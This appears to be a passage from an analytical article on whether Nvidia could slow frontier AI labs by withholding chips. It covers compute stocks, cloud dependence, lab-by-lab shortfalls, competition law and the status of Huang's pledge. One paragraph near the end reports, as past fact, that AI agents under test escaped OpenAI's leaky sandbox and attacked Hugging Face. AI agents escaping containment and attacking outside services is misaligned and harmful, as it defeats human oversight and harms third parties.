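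Research that Nvidia is supporting in the UK may eventually help with the second kind of check. That week it promised 250 million dollars' worth of computing time. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that researchers will get 50 million dollars' worth a year for five years through Nvidia's cloud partners in the country. The universities involved include Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (trend.at, 2026) reports that the researchers will use it partly to test agents and find ways to reduce the risks. This is a lot of computing for a university, but Nvidia can easily afford it. It reported 107.6 billion dollars of data centre revenue for the three months to 25 October, or about 50 million dollars an hour.

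### What a halt in sales would leave running

If Nvidia stopped selling to a lab, the lab would still have the chips it was already using. The company said in 2025 that its processors have no kill switch and should not have one. Nvidia could withhold software updates and spare parts, but that would weaken the lab only slowly.

OpenAI could keep training and testing dangerous models without receiving another chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia processor that Epoch uses as its unit of computing power. With one million, a lab could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, so it could also nearly double its research capacity if it stopped serving them, though it would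 lose the revenue.

A second difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. To cut OpenAI off, Nvidia would have to persuade those companies not to rent it any new Nvidia chips, or stop supplying them too.

Nvidia would find it hard to withhold chips from the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz (2026) calculates that the cloud giants bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products last quarter, and notes that they are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. If Nvidia refused to supply Microsoft in order to stop OpenAI, it would hurt Microsoft's other customers and give Microsoft a strong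 reason to switch to other chips.

Nvidia has more influence over neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. It had 32 billion dollars invested in them at the end of October, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026), and they rely partly on its backing to pay for their data centres. Nvidia can reduce or cancel its commitments if a neocloud doesn't secure financing or open its data centre on time. It could add a condition about unsafe tenants, at least in new agreements.

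Even then, the lab could try to rent chips from another company. Epoch AI found in May that much of the world's AI computing power was not being used by the leading labs, but that may not be enough for a lab that wants to keep growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. To triple its computing power from that point, OpenAI would have needed the equivalent of another 3.5 million, or roughly a quarter of everything Nvidia had sold, and would have had to outbid many other customers for them.

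### Which labs would slow down

Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on what is measured. In August, 虎嗅网 put it at about 90 per cent of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. The lower figure probably includes the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres, so it is the better guide to what the labs could still use if Nvidia withheld its chips.

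Reliance on Nvidia varies widely between labs, which neither average shows. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips. Anthropic gets about half of its capacity, measured by electrical power, from Amazon's Trainium chips, and the rest from Nvidia and from Google's TPUs. Google's own fleet is about three-quarters TPUs.

Suppose that each lab plans to triple its computing power in a year, about as fast as OpenAI's electrical capacity has been growing. Nvidia then stops all supplies that could reach one lab, including through cloud companies, and that lab finds no replacement. Epoch estimates that chips go into service about six weeks to six months after Nvidia records the sale. If the lag is three months, chips already sold keep the lab on schedule until its computing power reaches 1.32 times the original amount, after which it gets no more Nvidia chips.

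A lab that depends entirely on Nvidia would stay at 1.32 for the rest of the year instead of growing to 3, a shortfall of 56 per cent. A lab that gets a quarter of its new chips from Nvidia would lose a quarter of that growth and end the year at 2.58, a shortfall of 14 per cent.

| Lab | Computing power at end of 2025, in H100s | Nvidia's assumed share of new chips | Shortfall after a year | Time behind plan |
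|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | All | 56% | 9 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | A quarter | 14% | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | A quarter | 14% | 7 weeks |

The computing power figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the true figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. The one-quarter figure for Anthropic is a guess, because Epoch does not divide the non-Amazon half of Anthropic's chips between Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's mix of chips has since changed. It began renting from CoreWeave and from Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2026, which probably increased its use of Nvidia chips. But 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic has also signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for other makers' chips, and Epoch AI (2026) expects Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, to sell them directly to Anthropic.

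OpenAI would suffer most, and it has started to protect itself by designing a chip with Broadcom. It could also buy from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning customers even before Huang resigned. But a lab that Nvidia refused would struggle to replace Nvidia's chips within a year. Huang expects demand for AI hardware to exceed supply for years, so other makers have few chips to spare. The lab's engineers would also have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's processors.

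Nvidia could therefore slow OpenAI considerably within a year, but it would barely affect Google. This difference has little to do with how safe either company is. If Google DeepMind ran the more dangerous experiments, withholding chips would still delay it by only a few weeks. A cut might not slow frontier AI development as a whole either, because in a shortage Nvidia would sell the refused chips to another buyer, quite possibly another lab.

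Withholding new chips would not stop a particular test. Even if Nvidia had learned in June that OpenAI's sandbox leaked and had stopped deliveries the same day, the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face in July, using chips that were already running.

### Contracts, competition law and Nvidia's investments

Nvidia can decline a new order more easily than it can withhold chips it has already agreed to deliver. Unless the contract lets Nvidia suspend delivery over safety concerns, the buyer could sue for its losses. The buyer would usually be a cloud company, which could fairly argue that it had done nothing unsafe itself.

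American competition law would probably allow Nvidia to refuse a customer. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a company may generally choose whom it deals with, as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A refused lab might argue that Nvidia wanted to help the AI developers it has invested in. To stop OpenAI from getting any new chips, Nvidia would need AMD, Amazon and Google to refuse as well. An agreement among them would be riskier than Nvidia refusing alone because it could be an illegal boycott, especially since Google runs a competing lab.

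European law is stricter with dominant companies, which need a good reason to cut off an established customer, and safety may not be enough. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, defended restricting sales of its cartridges by arguing that rivals' nails were unsafe to use with them. In 1991 a European court rejected this defence, holding that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous when public authorities have the power to do so. Nvidia would have a better argument for withholding chips over a lab's experiments than over the lab's products, because the EU's AI Act exempts testing before release and leaves the authorities with less power over it.

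Huang said the labs account for 25 to 30 per cent of demand, which would be 27 to 32 billion dollars of last quarter's data centre revenue. Refusing one lab would cost Nvidia much less than that while other buyers are waiting for chips, which makes the pledge more believable. But Nvidia announced plans in 2025 to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the pledge less believable, because a cut that seriously harmed either lab would reduce the value of Nvidia's own stake. It would also harm any neocloud that had borrowed money to build data centres for that lab. However, an investor can ask a company difficult questions in private, and Huang said a conversation would come first.

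### Whether the pledge still stands

When Huang resigned, Nvidia made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said in the company's announcement that he expected "customer commitments" to continue without interruption. Five days later, Kress told investors on a call that Nvidia's commitment to its customers would not change (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Both were reassuring customers that Nvidia would keep supplying chips, rather than warning that it might stop.

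Kress neither confirmed nor withdrew Huang's pledge in her reported remarks, and there is no sign that anyone asked her about it. *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that, when asked about a Democratic-led Congress that might want AI to slow down, she talked about public opposition to data centres and the need to explain to communities what jobs the centres would bring.

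On the same call, Jones said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, AsiaOne reports. The board reinstated him six days later, on 23 November, according to Stanciuc's report, so he is again in a position to keep his pledge. But he made it in answer to an interviewer's question, and customers cannot look up what would lead Nvidia to cut off their supply. If Nvidia wanted labs to take the threat into account, it could write the conditions into its sales contracts and specify who would judge whether a lab had broken them.
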